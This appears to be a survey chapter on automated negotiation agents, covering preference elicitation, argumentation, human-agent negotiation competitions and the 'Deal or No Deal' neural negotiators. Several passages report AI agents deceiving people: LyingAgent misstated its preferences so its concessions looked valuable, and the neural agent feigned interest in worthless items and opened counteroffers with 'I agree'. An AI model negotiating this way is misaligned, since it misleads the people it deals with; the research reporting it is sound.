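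An answer about one deal can also reveal something about others. In the job example, a candidate who prefers a low salary with full remote work to a high salary with none has shown that remote work matters more to her. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation* (Magra, Baarslag and Spreij) describes the user's whole utility function with a limited set of parameters, so the agent can use an answer about one deal to revise its estimates of others. This is especially useful when people don't want to answer many questions, as with requests for personal data. *Automated privacy negotiations with preference uncertainty* (Filipczuk, Baarslag and colleagues, 2022) proposes agents that learn users' preferences while negotiating privacy permissions with service providers.

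### How much should the user delegate?

A user can also keep the final decision. The Pocket Negotiator, developed at TU Delft, helps a user prepare for a negotiation and suggests offers, but the user decides what to propose or accept. The user can catch a mistake in the estimated preferences before it leads to a bad deal. But the user has to stay involved, which is impractical when household devices negotiate many small energy contracts.

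Baarslag and colleagues suggest that the agent search for possible deals and bring them to the user for feedback, much as a union's negotiator can settle within certain limits but must consult the members about anything else. The difficulty is deciding when to interrupt the user. The Hybrid Intelligence league that ANAC plans for 2027 will let researchers compare agents that work with a human partner.

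Baarslag and colleagues also argue that users need to understand the consequences of delegating, even if they can't predict each offer. An agent may have good reason to be unpredictable to its opponent, but it can still tell the user what range of results to expect. When the stakes are high, it should also report the risk of a bad result. In the first section's example, the holdout averaged 0.65 overall but only 0.3 in its worst 10% of negotiations, while the splitter always got 0.5. A candidate who urgently needs a job might therefore choose the splitter.

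Users may also care how an agent gets a deal. People sometimes show less concern for fairness when another person negotiates for them, although some research suggests that they act more ethically when they use a computer agent. Baarslag and colleagues would hold users responsible for both the goals they give an agent and the principles it follows. A ranking of deals can't express a principle such as "don't mislead my suppliers", so the user has to state it separately.

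## What does an agent gain by giving reasons for its offers?

An offer gives the other side some evidence of what an agent wants but not why the agent wants it, so the other side can't suggest a different way to meet the same need. Agents that only trade offers also treat each side's preferences as fixed, even if those preferences rest on a mistake.

With the employer in the first section who wants staff in the office, the even split was already efficient and worth 0.5 to each side. Suppose the employer explains that it needs someone there on Mondays and Tuesdays, when customers visit. The candidate can then propose working from home on the other three days. If that meets 90% of the employer's need, a middle salary with this arrangement is worth 0.56 to the candidate and 0.78 to the employer. The two sides could not have reached this deal by trading offers, because it wasn't on their list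 of options.

This is interest-based negotiation, in which the parties discuss the goals behind their demands. It is a type of argumentation-based negotiation, in which agents give reasons for their offers and refusals. Giving a reason is risky because once the candidate knows how much those two days matter to the employer, she may insist on a high salary. The employer would still get 0.63, more than from the even split, but it can't know in advance whether its explanation will uncover a better deal or only weaken its position.

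### Two agents and one nail

*Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing* (Parsons, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) gives an example in which one agent wants to hang a picture and another a mirror. The picture agent has a hammer, a screw and a screwdriver, but no nail. The mirror agent has a nail. If they could only trade offers, the picture agent might propose its screw and screwdriver in return for the nail. The mirror agent would refuse, because the only way it knows to hang a mirror is with a hammer and a nail.

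In the example, the picture agent asks for the nail and sends its plan along with the request. The mirror agent replies that it needs the nail for its mirror. That tells the picture agent which goal lies behind the refusal, and it knows another way to reach that goal, since a mirror can also hang from a screw. It sends this second plan and explains that it would hand over the screw and screwdriver, which it doesn't need. The mirror agent then gives up the nail, and both can hang what they want. (The mirror agent had no hammer, so its original plan would have failed without the other agent's help anyway.)

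Parsons and colleagues define an argument as a conclusion and the steps that lead to it. Each step is either something the agent already believes or something that follows from earlier steps by a stated rule. The agent has to include the rules, because the other side may reason by different ones.

A rebuttal attacks the conclusion of an argument. The mirror agent's reply is a rebuttal because it concludes that the nail should stay where it is. An undercut attacks a step in the argument, such as a premise. The picture agent's second message undercuts the claim that the mirror agent needs the nail. That claim depended on a rule that an agent with only one plan for reaching a goal must obtain everything the plan requires. The rule stops applying once the mirror agent knows a second plan.

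In this model, two agents are in conflict only when they have opposite intentions or when one intends to change what the other believes, wants or intends, so they can hold different beliefs without conflict. An agent accepts a proposal if it can build neither a rebuttal nor an undercut to the argument for it. If it can build one, the two agents look for another way to reach the original goal. If the argument contradicts itself, the sender needs a new proposal.

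If the agents use full first-order logic, a search for a counterargument may run forever when none exists, so an agent might never discover that it has no objection. Parsons and colleagues point out that the search is much faster if the agents use only simple if-then rules. Prakken, in *A Model of Negotiation as Argumentation*, objects that the model doesn't capture how the first request for the nail becomes acceptable again. Under the model's definitions, an argument loses standing as soon as someone can build a rebuttal, and it doesn't regain standing when a third argument undercuts that rebuttal. The example works because the mirror agent changes its beliefs and can no longer build its rebuttal.

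### Threats, promises and appeals

An agent can also use arguments to try to change how much the other side values a deal. *Dispute Mediation* (Sycara, 1990) describes PERSUADER, a program that mediates hypothetical disputes between companies and unions. It proposes a settlement based on similar past disputes and on estimates of each side's utility. If one side refuses, the program either improves the settlement or looks for an argument that will change that side's view of it. In one case, it plans to change the weight a company gives to seniority rights by convincing the company that these rights would make the plant more efficient.

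In the job example, suppose the candidate convinces the employer who wants staff in the office that people get just as much done at home, and the employer lowers the weight of office work from 0.7 to 0.5. The employer's estimate of a low salary with full remote work then rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the same as the even split. The candidate gets 0.6 from this deal, compared with 0.5 from the even split. If her claim is true, she has corrected a mistake and the deal is efficient. If it is false, the employer has accepted a deal worth no more to it than no deal. A researcher who measured the result with the employer's new weights would miss this difference.

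Sycara later worked with Sarit Kraus and others on a logical model of persuasive arguments. Parsons and colleagues list the model's five types of argument, which the table illustrates with a candidate asking for remote work.

| Type | The candidate's argument | What the employer has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | She will take another job if the employer refuses | The other job exists and she would take it |
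| Promised reward | She will start a month early if the employer agrees | She will keep her word |
| Appeal to precedent | The last person in the job worked from home | This is true and the two cases are alike |
| Appeal to prevailing practice | Most competitors allow it | This is true and a good reason to do the same |
| Appeal to self-interest | The employer would save on office space | The saving is real |

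The employer can't check the candidate's threats and promises when she makes them, because they depend on what she will do later. The appeals concern facts that the employer may be able to look up.

Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998) also tested agents that argue. Two self-interested agents had a task that neither could complete alone, and they always tried arguing before they made a new plan. Neither had another possible partner, so each could finish the task only by persuading the other. An agent with many possible partners can ask someone else if one refuses.

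### When does arguing pay?

Karunatillake and Jennings, in *Is it worth arguing?* (2004), compared these choices in a simulated society of 75 agents that had to buy services from one another. Each agent's task had 50 steps and paid about £10,000, less roughly £50 for every step of delay. After a refusal, an agent could do one of three things:

- **Argue.** It haggled with the seller, which explained each refusal by saying either that it was busy or what its minimum price was. The seller could also suggest other times.
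- **Evade.** It made each seller a single offer, at the highest price it could afford, and moved on if the seller refused.
- **Re-plan.** It put the step off and paid the penalty.

Arguing helped most when partners were scarce. When every agent knew only one supplier of each service, societies that evaded lost £394,250 to delays, more than half of all the rewards available, while those that argued lost £213,487. But when agents knew six suppliers of each service, societies that always evaded lost less than those that always argued. The next table shows the results when every agent knew all 25 suppliers.

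| Strategy | Messages | Lost to delays |
|---|---|---|
| Always evade | 33,837 | £21,689 |
| Always argue | 51,425 | £24,919 |
| Argue with the first supplier, then evade | 38,608 | £14,874 |
| Evade, then argue with the last supplier | 28,500 | £15,801 |

Karunatillake and Jennings recommend arguing only as a last resort, because this kept losses low with the fewest messages of the four strategies. Agents that always argued did worst, partly because they bargained sellers down to low prices. Other buyers then outbid them, and the sellers broke their agreements. Sellers paid no penalty for this, and a penalty might have made arguing more successful. The differences in losses were small compared with total rewards of about £750,000.

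These comparisons don't isolate the value of giving reasons, because the agents that argued also made several offers where the others made one. A further test isolated it by having agents haggle with and without explanations. Explanations reduced the number of messages, especially for the agents that argued most, because a buyer told that a seller is busy doesn't waste time raising its offer. The test doesn't show that explanations led to better deals.

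The experiment also assumed that agents tell the truth, even when a seller states its minimum price. A self-interested seller would overstate that minimum to get a higher price, so the buyer could no longer rely on the explanation.

In *Dialogue games that agents play within a society* (2009), Karunatillake, Jennings and colleagues tested arguments about facts. Thirty agents traded services, and their roles obliged them to provide certain services to one another or pay compensation. No agent knew all the roles, so one might not realize that it owed another 100, and pay nothing. In some simulations, the underpaid agent accepted this. In others, it asked why, and the two agents compared their justifications, corrected errors and filled in missing information.

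Agents in both versions earned less when they started with less knowledge, but earnings fell more slowly among those that argued. Agents that started with 60% of the facts about their obligations knew about 90% by the end of the simulation if they could argue, and still 60% if they could not. Arguing also reduced the total number of messages, except when agents began with complete knowledge or none, in which case no arguments took place. Each argument took extra messages, but the agents could use what they learned in all their later negotiations.

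The two experiments seem to disagree about timing. In the first, agents did well to leave arguing until last, whereas Karunatillake and colleagues found in 2009 that arguing earlier in a negotiation was more efficient. This may be because a seller's busy afternoon matters mainly to the current deal, while a corrected belief about someone's role remains useful, so it helps to correct it early.

In both experiments, the advantage of arguing shrank as resources became more plentiful. In the 2009 experiment, the resources were the obligations, because an agent that is owed many services has more ways to get what it needs. Agents also did better when they could trade these obligations.

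The 2009 experiment shows that agents can use a dispute to find out which facts they are missing. It doesn't show that they need to argue to get this benefit, because the agents that didn't argue had no other way to fill the gaps in their knowledge. A public list of roles might have achieved the same result with fewer messages.

### Language, checks and honesty

An agent can use another agent's reasons only if it understands them. The picture and mirror agents shared a vocabulary for owning, giving and hanging things, and Parsons and colleagues left for later work how agents with different rules of reasoning could argue about those rules. Designers can make the task easier by limiting what agents argue about. Van Veenen and Prakken's *A Protocol for Arguing about Rejections in Negotiation* lets an agent explain why it rejected an offer and lets the other side dispute the explanation. If a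 candidate rejects a job because she wrongly thinks the office is an hour away, the employer can correct her instead of improving an offer that was already good enough.

The agents also need a way to check whether a claim is true. In the 2009 experiment, they used a built-in test that judged each premise valid or invalid. The researchers varied the test's accuracy but did not have to build a system that could investigate claims. An employer can look up whether a previous employee worked from home, but it has no similar way to check a candidate's goals or the least she would accept.

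Parsons and colleagues avoided this difficulty by making their agents trusting and generous. One rule makes an agent believe whatever another agent reports as its belief, and another makes it give away anything it doesn't intend to use when somebody asks. Without the first rule, the mirror agent would have to find out for itself whether a screw can hold a mirror. Without the second, the picture agent could demand payment for the screwdriver. A less honest picture agent might invent a plan that doesn't work just to get the nail, and a mirror agent with no mirror could claim to need the nail so that it could sell it for more. The 2004 and 2009 experiments ruled out deception too. (Later agents learned to make false claims of this kind about what they wanted.)

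The telephone auction in the first section gave each carrier a reason to bid its true cost. None of these argument systems gives an agent a comparable reason to reveal its true goals. Concern for its reputation might give it one, but the 2004 experiment left that out.

Language models ease the first of these requirements, since they can read and write reasons in ordinary language without a shared formal logic. Liu and colleagues' agents, which simulate replies before choosing a message, could in principle judge whether a justification would help before sending it. But the results don't separate the effect of a reason from that of the price that came with it. Doing so would require giving agents the same offers with and without the reason. *Communicate-Predict-Act* (Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein, 2026) studies a broader subject than argument, the social intelligence of language models in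 multiplayer games that mix cooperation and competition.

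## How well do software agents bargain with people?

People bargain less predictably than programs, which follow fixed rules. They make few offers, take offence, and reject deals that they should accept by their own stated preferences. In *Automated Negotiations*, Lin and Kraus argue that agents meant to negotiate with people must be tested with people, and they review seven that were.

### Why good strategies fail

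A person and an agent usually exchange no more than 20 or 30 offers, so a frequency model has little data to learn from and holding out is riskier. A Boulware agent makes much of its concession in the last tenth of the time. In a negotiation of 20 offers, a person would have only about two offers in which to notice the change and respond.

People also compare their own result with the other side's. Suppose the candidate's agent offers a middle salary with full remote work, which is worth 0.35 to the employer and 0.8 to the candidate. No deal is worth 0.3 to the employer, so a program that maximises the employer's utility accepts. A human manager might resent the gap between the two utilities. If she subtracts half of it from her own, the deal is worth 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.125 to her, and she prefers no deal. She would refuse even if she subtracted only an eighth of the gap.

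The ultimatum game is a simpler case. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case both get nothing. If both cared only about money, the first player would offer the smallest possible amount and the second would accept it. But suppose, using invented figures, that the sum is £100 and that 20% of people would accept £10, 70% would accept £30, 90% would accept £40 and 98% would accept £50. The first player would then keep an average of £18, £49, £54 or £49 respectively, so the best of these offers is £40.

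In longer negotiations, some agents have followed an equilibrium strategy, which is the best reply to an opponent who also plays perfectly. Lin and Kraus report that such an agent frustrated people by repeating the same offer, and the talks often ended without a deal. None of the seven agents they review uses this strategy. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) lists an agent that combines an equilibrium strategy with hand-written rules of thumb. In a simulated fishing dispute, the agent did significantly better than people in one of the two roles.

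People may also behave differently when they know they are bargaining with a program. Lin and Kraus cite an ultimatum experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, in which people rejected unfair offers from a person significantly more often than unfair offers from a computer. An unfair offer from an agent might therefore be rejected more often if people think the agent is human.

### QOAgent and KBAgent

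Lin, Kraus and colleagues tested an agent called QOAgent in the job interview and the tobacco negotiation, which students later encountered in the Genius experiments. The rules were looser than in ANAC. Each side could send several messages per turn, including questions and unenforced promises. If time ran out, a status quo outcome applied.

QOAgent assumes the other side belongs to one of a few types, each with its own utility function. For example, one type might care about long-term prospects, while another has a narrower outlook. After every offer or reply, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each type. To choose an offer, it uses a maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst value is highest. If an agent applied this rule to the two sides' utilities in the job example, it would choose a low salary with full remote work, because the worse-off side still gets 0.6.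 The rule doesn't require the other side to maximise utility. QOAgent also randomises some of its choices, which makes it harder to manipulate.

According to Lin and Kraus, QOAgent reached more agreements than its human counterparts and got more utility for itself. The two sides' combined utility was also higher than when two people negotiated, so the agent did more than take utility from the other side. However, *Human-Agent Decision-making* records a significant advantage in only one of the two roles. An earlier agent from the same researchers also did significantly better than people on one side of the negotiation and no differently on the other, according to Wilkenfeld, Barry and colleagues (2006) in *An Automated Agent for Bilateral Negotiations with Bounded Rational Agents*.

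QOAgent can't represent a person who fits none of its types, and it can perform worse when there are many offers to consider. In *Facing the challenge of human-agent negotiations via effective general opponent modeling*, Oshrat, Lin and Kraus (2009) gave QOAgent's successor, KBAgent, a database of other people's past negotiations to learn from. KBAgent meets each person only once, but it uses the database to estimate what people are likely to propose and how likely they are to accept a given deal.

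Suppose that, with full remote work, 18 of 20 earlier employers accepted a low salary and only 6 of 20 accepted a middle salary. Suppose also that the first deal is worth 0.6 to the candidate, the second 0.8, and no deal 0.3. If the candidate's agent has one offer left, the expected value of offering the first deal is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.57, and that of offering the second is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. The calculation doesn't depend on why people refuse the second deal. Few earlier players will have considered exactly the same deal, so KBAgent uses density estimation, a statistical method that also gives weight to similar cases.

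KBAgent got more utility than QOAgent and did significantly better than people in both roles. Both agents used the same kind of decision-making and some randomness, so KBAgent's database is the most likely reason for the improvement. A later agent, NegoChat, kept KBAgent's algorithms and added aspiration adaptation theory, according to which people set a goal for each issue and adjust them one at a time, without calculating a total utility.

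### What else agents learned from earlier players

Katz and Kraus built an agent that played the ultimatum game against a different person each time. If someone accepted £40, the agent recorded every larger offer as a success too, and if someone refused £20, it recorded every smaller offer as a failure. It offered the next person less after an acceptance and more after a refusal. Lin and Kraus report that it earned more on average than people did. A version with additional databases for men and for women earned still more, but separate databases help only where men and women behave differently.

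Other researchers used Colored Trails, a board game in which players trade coloured chips that they need to cross the board. Gal and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a person would accept a proposed trade. The agent that used this model did better than people, and also better than agents that relied on the Nash equilibrium or on Nash's bargaining solution. Ficici and Pfeffer trained an agent for the same game on negotiations between people, and it performed about as well as people did. (Neural agents have since bargained with people too, and *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* reports social welfare comparable to that of people trading with one another.)

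Data on earlier players did not always help this much. AutONA, by Byde and colleagues, negotiated over the price and quantity of a product and used data from previous experiments to estimate what price each partner would accept. People did not detect which negotiator was the program, but it left many negotiations unfinished and did worse than people. After the researchers adjusted its settings, it did about as well as people.

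An experiment by Jonker and colleagues shows why researchers need to pair agents with people. When two agents negotiated a sale, the buyer usually got more than when two people did. But when human buyers faced an agent, they did somewhat better than the agent buyers had. The researchers believe the people made the agent concede more than they conceded themselves. Pairs of agents had looked better than pairs of people only because neither agent pushed as hard as these people did.

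### Virtual humans and displayed emotion

Researchers have built virtual humans, which are animated characters that can hold a conversation, to train people in negotiation. In one scenario Lin and Kraus describe, trainees try to convince a virtual doctor to move his clinic out of a war zone. The doctor chooses a strategy based on how much he trusts the trainee, how much control he has over the negotiation, and how the likely outcome compares with the best one he can hope for. For example, he may become aggressive if the negotiation is going badly for him.

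The character could consider only offers its designers had foreseen, so trainees had to keep to those. Traum and colleagues, who developed its negotiation strategies, report that people enjoyed using the system and learned from their mistakes. The researchers were more concerned with the system as a whole than with the character's negotiating skill, so these tests don't show how good a deal the character could get.

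A character with a face can also display emotions. Psychologists had found that people concede more to an angry opponent than to a happy one, and in 2011 Celso de Melo, Peter Carnevale and Jonathan Gratch tested whether the same is true of software. Participants knew they were negotiating with a computer. The agent showed anger, happiness or no emotion, either in its face or in text. People conceded more to the angry agent than to the happy one in both cases.

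People may concede more to an angry agent because anger suggests that it is close to its limit. If so, the effect should weaken once people notice that the agent looks angry whatever they offer. A larger concession also doesn't show whether the person would deal with the same agent again, a question participants were asked in the first human-agent league.

### Points and likeability in the first human-agent league

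The 2017 league used IAGO, a browser-based platform by Mell and Gratch that allows the preference statements, emotional displays and partial offers mentioned earlier. With partial offers, a candidate could, for example, settle remote work first and salary later. *Results of the First Annual Human-Agent League* (Mell, Gratch and colleagues, 2018) reports that people chose their messages from a fixed list, while agents could write anything.

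Each person had ten minutes to divide four kinds of items with an agent. There were six items of the kind that both sides valued most. The two sides valued two other kinds differently, so they could gain by trading. Each side would get a minimum number of points if they failed to agree. The organisers recruited 25 people in the United States for each agent, and nobody met more than one agent. People who did better earned more lottery tickets for a $10 prize. The organisers excluded ten people whose agents crashed.

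Afterwards, people rated on a seven-point scale how satisfied they were with the deal, how much they liked their opponent, and how willing they were to negotiate with it again. The organisers gave separate prizes for points and for this likeability rating. They also tested Pinocchio, a sample agent whose code they had given to every team.

| Agent | How it bargained | Tone | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
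| Pinocchio | Asked about preferences, then answered offers with fair partial ones | Only positive emotions | (sample agent) |
| LyingAgent | Misstated its preferences so that its concessions looked valuable | Friendly | First for points |
| Cena | Opened by demanding 90% of the value and conceded slowly until the last three minutes | Aggressive | Second for points |
| Wotan | Opened high but conceded further and faster than Cena | Neutral | First for likeability |
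| Elphaba | Tracked whether the person's statements contradicted one another | Angry, happy or sad, depending on how reliable the person seemed | Second for likeability |
| Murphy | Assumed the worst about the person's preferences | Occasional jokes | None |

LyingAgent averaged 9.64 points more than Pinocchio, the free sample agent, and Cena averaged 6.86 more. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference between these two winners was not. People liked every entry less than Pinocchio, including Wotan and Elphaba, which won the likeability prizes. Wotan came closest, at 1.18 points below Pinocchio on the seven-point scale, a difference that was not quite significant. Elphaba was 1.47 points below, which was significant.

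People tended to like an agent less when it took a larger share of the points. The trend was clear for Cena and Wotan and appeared for every agent except LyingAgent, which took close to 70% of the value while people believed the deal was fair. Part of this pattern arises because one of the three questions the organisers used to measure likeability asked about satisfaction with the deal, so the rating partly reflects how many points the person got.

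Cena's ratings fell when it sent more messages, while Wotan's rose. Mell and colleagues attribute the difference to what the messages said, since Cena's were aggressive. Cena's high score isn't good evidence that anger raises an agent's score, because Cena also opened with an extreme demand and conceded late. Wotan's rating is equally hard to interpret, because Mell and colleagues describe its emotional displays as neutral in one passage and positive in another.

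Most agents also made poor use of what people told them. Few people lied about their preferences, so what they said should have helped agents find good trades. Yet none of the agents scored significantly more overall when people stated more preferences, and Elphaba scored less. LyingAgent did score more once the researchers controlled for the number of offers it made, because it needed accurate information to mislead people. Some of these correlations may be due to chance, since the researchers tested many with only about 25 people per agent.

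### Favours between rounds

Mell and colleagues expected agents like Cena and LyingAgent to do worse if they negotiated with the same person again, and planned repeated negotiations for later leagues.

Repeated meetings also let the two sides exchange favours. Suppose an item is worth 10 points to the agent and 4 to the person today, and the values are reversed tomorrow. If the person gives up the item today and the agent returns the favour tomorrow, each gets 10 points over the two days. If each instead takes the item on the day it is worth less to them, each gets only 4. The exchange can't be completed in one day, so the person has to trust the agent to repay her.

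In 2015, Mell, Lucas and Gratch had people bargain with software agents in a series of Colored Trails negotiations. People found more efficient deals over the series when the agent asked for favours. The agents that repaid those favours earned the most for themselves.

### The 2025 pilot and the 2026 league

The 2025 pilot ranked its human participants rather than the agents. ANAC's *HAN 2025 Pilot* (2025) lists 27 participants, all recruited at an AI conference. They negotiated with an agent for up to five minutes or 100 offers. The scenarios were a trade based on the supply-chain league, a division of survival tools on an island, and a division of groceries. The page lists 1,452 negotiations, four fewer than the organisers' later paper.

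| Scenario | Negotiations | Agreement rate | People's average score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 446 | 49% | 36.5 |
| Island | 477 | 47% | 30.9 |
| Grocery | 529 | 40% | 29.8 |

More than half of these negotiations ended without a deal, but the scoring rules may explain much of that. If someone negotiated more than four times in a scenario, only their best three results counted. A keen player could refuse a decent deal without hurting their score and try again for an excellent one. Five people negotiated more than 100 times each and account for over half of all the negotiations. The two winners, Hossein Savari and Shota Takayama, played 177 and 203 times and scored 95.6 and 95.4. Takayama was not a typical member of the public, since he also built Rchan, one of that year's winning supply-chain agents.

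Aydoğan and colleagues conclude from the pilot that agents need to suit people better and explain themselves more. The published figures don't compare agents with each other, so they can't show which strategies work better with people.

The 2026 league ranked agents again. *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition at IJCAI 2026* (Baarslag, 2026) announced that both sides could write free text alongside their offers. Teams could program a strategy, combine separate bidding, acceptance and opponent-modelling parts, or write instructions for a language model. The agents first negotiated with language models that simulated people with different personalities, and the organisers then planned to test selected agents with people recruited online. Screening agents this way saves money, but it may exclude some that negotiate well with people and poorly with simulated ones.

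The new interface may also make people easier opponents for an agent. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions* (2026), it shows people how their utility has changed during the negotiation and how the offers are distributed, which the organisers hope will encourage rational behaviour. A manager without such a display might not notice that an offer is good, so an agent's results in the league may not hold in ordinary negotiations. The call also promises prizes to the best human negotiators and again counts only their best sessions. People can therefore let a deal fail without hurting their own score, even though the failure lowers the agent's average.

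The organisers ranked agents by the utility they got and also used questionnaires to find out how people saw them. ANAC's *Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) records that they announced winners for both individual advantage and subjective evaluation on 20 August 2026. The leaderboard on the same page is a frozen table from one of the season's automated tournaments, not the final result. It puts Closerv22 first with 5,948 points and NegotiatorX second with 5,844. ANAC's *Tournament 19180 Results* shows that each agent had only 24 negotiations, with possible scores from 0 to 10,000, so a gap of 104 points means little. NegotiatorX is on the organisers' list of entries that broke the naming rules and is missing from the list of agents in the official competition.

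## How were neural networks trained to bargain in ordinary language?

Most of the agents described so far exchanged structured offers, and those that used words usually picked from messages a designer had written. In 2017, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook and Georgia Tech trained a neural network to read the other side's messages and write its own replies, using only recorded conversations. They report in *Deal or No Deal* that the network learned fluent English for its task but gave in too easily. When they trained it to score points, it bargained harder, and more of its negotiations with people failed.

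### Books, hats and balls

Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls) between them. Each player has private values for the items, and the full set is worth 10 points to each. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. They write to each other freely until one marks that they have a deal. Each then separately enters who gets what, and if the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns they may also give up, in which case both score zero.

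In one negotiation, an agent valued the book at 6, the hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing. Its human partner valued the book at 3, the hat at 1 and each ball at 2. The person offered to take only the book, which would have given the person 3 points and the agent 4. The agent kept asking for the book and the hat, and the person settled for the balls. The agent got 10 points and the person 6, both more than under the person's proposal. Giving the person the hat as well would also have been Pareto-efficient, with 6 points for the agent and 7 for the person.

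To get training data, Lewis and colleagues paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to play the game with each other. They collected 5,808 dialogues based on 2,236 sets of items and values, and kept 252 of these sets for testing. Dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. People reached a deal 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 on average, and 76.9% of their deals were efficient. Workers received 15 cents per dialogue and a 5-cent bonus only for a maximum score, so they earned no more for a mediocre deal than for a failed negotiation.

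### Learning to imitate people

The model consists of recurrent neural networks, which read text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it as a list of numbers. One network reads the agent's goals as six numbers, which give the quantity of each item and its value to the agent. Another reads and writes the dialogue. Two more go through the finished dialogue, one forwards and one backwards, to work out who gets what.

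At each step, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise this loss:

L = − Σ log p(word | earlier words, goals) − 0.5 × Σ log p(item split | dialogue, goals)

The first sum is small when the model gives a high probability to the words people wrote, and the second is small when it correctly predicts the deal they entered. Each dialogue provides two training examples, one from each player's side. The model learns to predict both players' words, so it can also simulate a partner.

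The model learned English entirely from its training data, and its dialogue network had only 128 hidden units. It still produced mostly fluent sentences, although 76% of its messages in conversations with a copy of itself appeared word for word in the training data. The training did not reward good deals, however. "Deal" and "ok" are common replies in the data, and there are many more ways to word a counteroffer than an acceptance, so each counteroffer gets a lower probability. The imitation agent therefore accepted offers too readily. In negotiations with people, it averaged 4.7 points and they averaged 5.8.

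### Training for points

Lewis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises and its parameters change according to the result. The agent negotiated with a fixed copy of the imitation model in 4,086 simulated conversations. After each one, the update was proportional to:

Σ γ^(T−t) × (r − μ) × ∇ log p(xₜ)

The sum runs over the words xₜ that the agent wrote. *r* is the agent's score, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue, and ∇ log p(xₜ) is the direction of parameter change that makes the word more likely. The discount γ = 0.95 gives later words more weight.

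Suppose the agent has averaged 5 points and now scores 8. Its last word gets a weight of 3, and a word 20 places earlier gets 3 × 0.95²⁰, or about 1.1. All its words become more likely in similar situations. If it had scored 2, the weights would be negative and the words would become less likely. The rule doesn't identify which words caused the result, so it also reinforces a clumsy sentence that happened to precede a good deal.

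### Looking ahead with rollouts

The other addition, rollouts, leaves the parameters alone and changes how the agent chooses a message. Before each turn, the agent does the following:

1. It drafts 10 candidate messages.
2. It simulates the rest of the conversation five times after each candidate, writing both sides' words.
3. It predicts the deal at the end of each simulation and multiplies its own score by the probability the model gives to that deal. This allows for the risk that the two sides enter different deals and score zero.
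4. It averages the five results and sends the candidate with the highest average.

In an example from Lewis's slides, *Deal of No Deal*, the partner offers the agent one book and wants to keep the rest. The agent considers accepting the offer or demanding all three hats, and simulates each option twice.

| Candidate message | Simulated endings | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | 2 points, 2 points | 2 |
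| Demand all three hats | 9 points if the partner gives in, 6 if it offers two hats | 7.5 |

The agent therefore demands the hats. The example leaves out the probabilities in step 3. If they were 0.8 for the 9-point deal and 0.9 for the 6-point one, the demand would be worth (7.2 + 5.4) / 2 = 6.3, which is still much better than accepting.

The quality of the agent's choice depends on how accurately the simulated partner predicts a real person's responses. Suppose accepting were worth 6 points instead of 2. The demand would still look better at 7.5, but if a real person would walk away from it more than 20% of the time, the agent should accept. The imitation model was trained on people negotiating with other people, so it had seen few examples of how people respond to an agent that never gives way.

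### What did the higher scores cost?

Lewis and colleagues tested four agents on sets of items and values kept out of training. One agent only imitated people, and the other three added reinforcement learning, rollouts or both. When the opponent was the imitation model, these additions raised scores, agreement rates and efficiency. In each pair of scores below, the agent's own score comes first.

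| Agent | Average score | Average score in deals | Agreement rate | Efficient deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 vs 5.5 | 6.2 vs 6.2 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 vs 4.2 | 7.9 vs 4.7 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 vs 5.1 | 7.9 vs 5.5 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Both | 8.3 vs 4.2 | 8.8 vs 4.5 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

Against people, the results were much less favourable.

| Agent | Average score | Average score in deals | Agreement rate | Efficient deals |
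|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 4.7 vs 5.8 | 6.2 vs 7.6 | 76.5% | 66.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.3 vs 5.0 | 6.4 vs 7.5 | 67.3% | 69.1% |
| Rollouts | 5.2 vs 5.4 | 7.1 vs 7.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% |
| Both | 4.6 vs 4.2 | 8.0 vs 7.1 | 57.2% | 82.4% |

The agent with both additions got the best deals, averaging 8.0 points, but 43% of its talks with people failed. Counting failures as zero, it averaged 4.6 points, slightly less than the imitation agent. It outscored its human partners mainly because they averaged only 4.2 points, compared with 5.8 for people who negotiated with the imitation agent. Using rollouts alone would have earned a user the most points.

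The efficiency figures cover only completed deals. A failed negotiation is always inefficient in this game, because any division of the items would give at least one side something. When failures are included, the share of efficient results is 51% for the imitation agent, 56% with rollouts, only 47% with both additions, and 62% for pairs of people.

In negotiations with people, the agent that Lewis and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning scored higher on average than their imitation agent in completed deals (6.4 to 6.2) and did better relative to its partner, but it scored lower on average over all negotiations (4.3 to 4.7). Lewis and colleagues nevertheless say that reinforcement learning made their agent outperform the imitation agent. *Deal or no deal*, Facebook's announcement of the research, says that its best agent matched human negotiators but doesn't mention how often the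 talks failed.

People walked away because the agent often kept rephrasing the same demand. The imitation model tended to give in to this, but people often preferred zero points to yielding. The agent also sometimes began a message with "I agree" and then made a counteroffer, which frustrated its partners. In the training data, messages that opened this way usually came near the end of a dialogue and met little resistance, so the agent may have learned that the phrase helped an offer succeed. The agent also sometimes feigned interest in items that were worthless to it.

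Lewis and colleagues told participants they were dealing with other people, and few seemed to realise they weren't. This belief may have made them more willing to reject unfair offers, as in the ultimatum experiment described in the previous section.

### The "invented language"

During reinforcement learning, an agent's score depended on the deal, not on whether its messages were good English. When Lewis and colleagues let both agents learn at once, the two drifted away from English, and one produced lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me", with the last two words repeated many times. Writing like this didn't lower their scores as long as both agents still entered the same deal.

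The researchers limited the drift in two ways. They kept the partner fixed, so the agent had to keep writing messages that a model of human English could respond to. They also followed every four reinforcement updates with an update on the human dialogues. To check the result, they measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text that people wrote:

perplexity = exp(−average log p(word))

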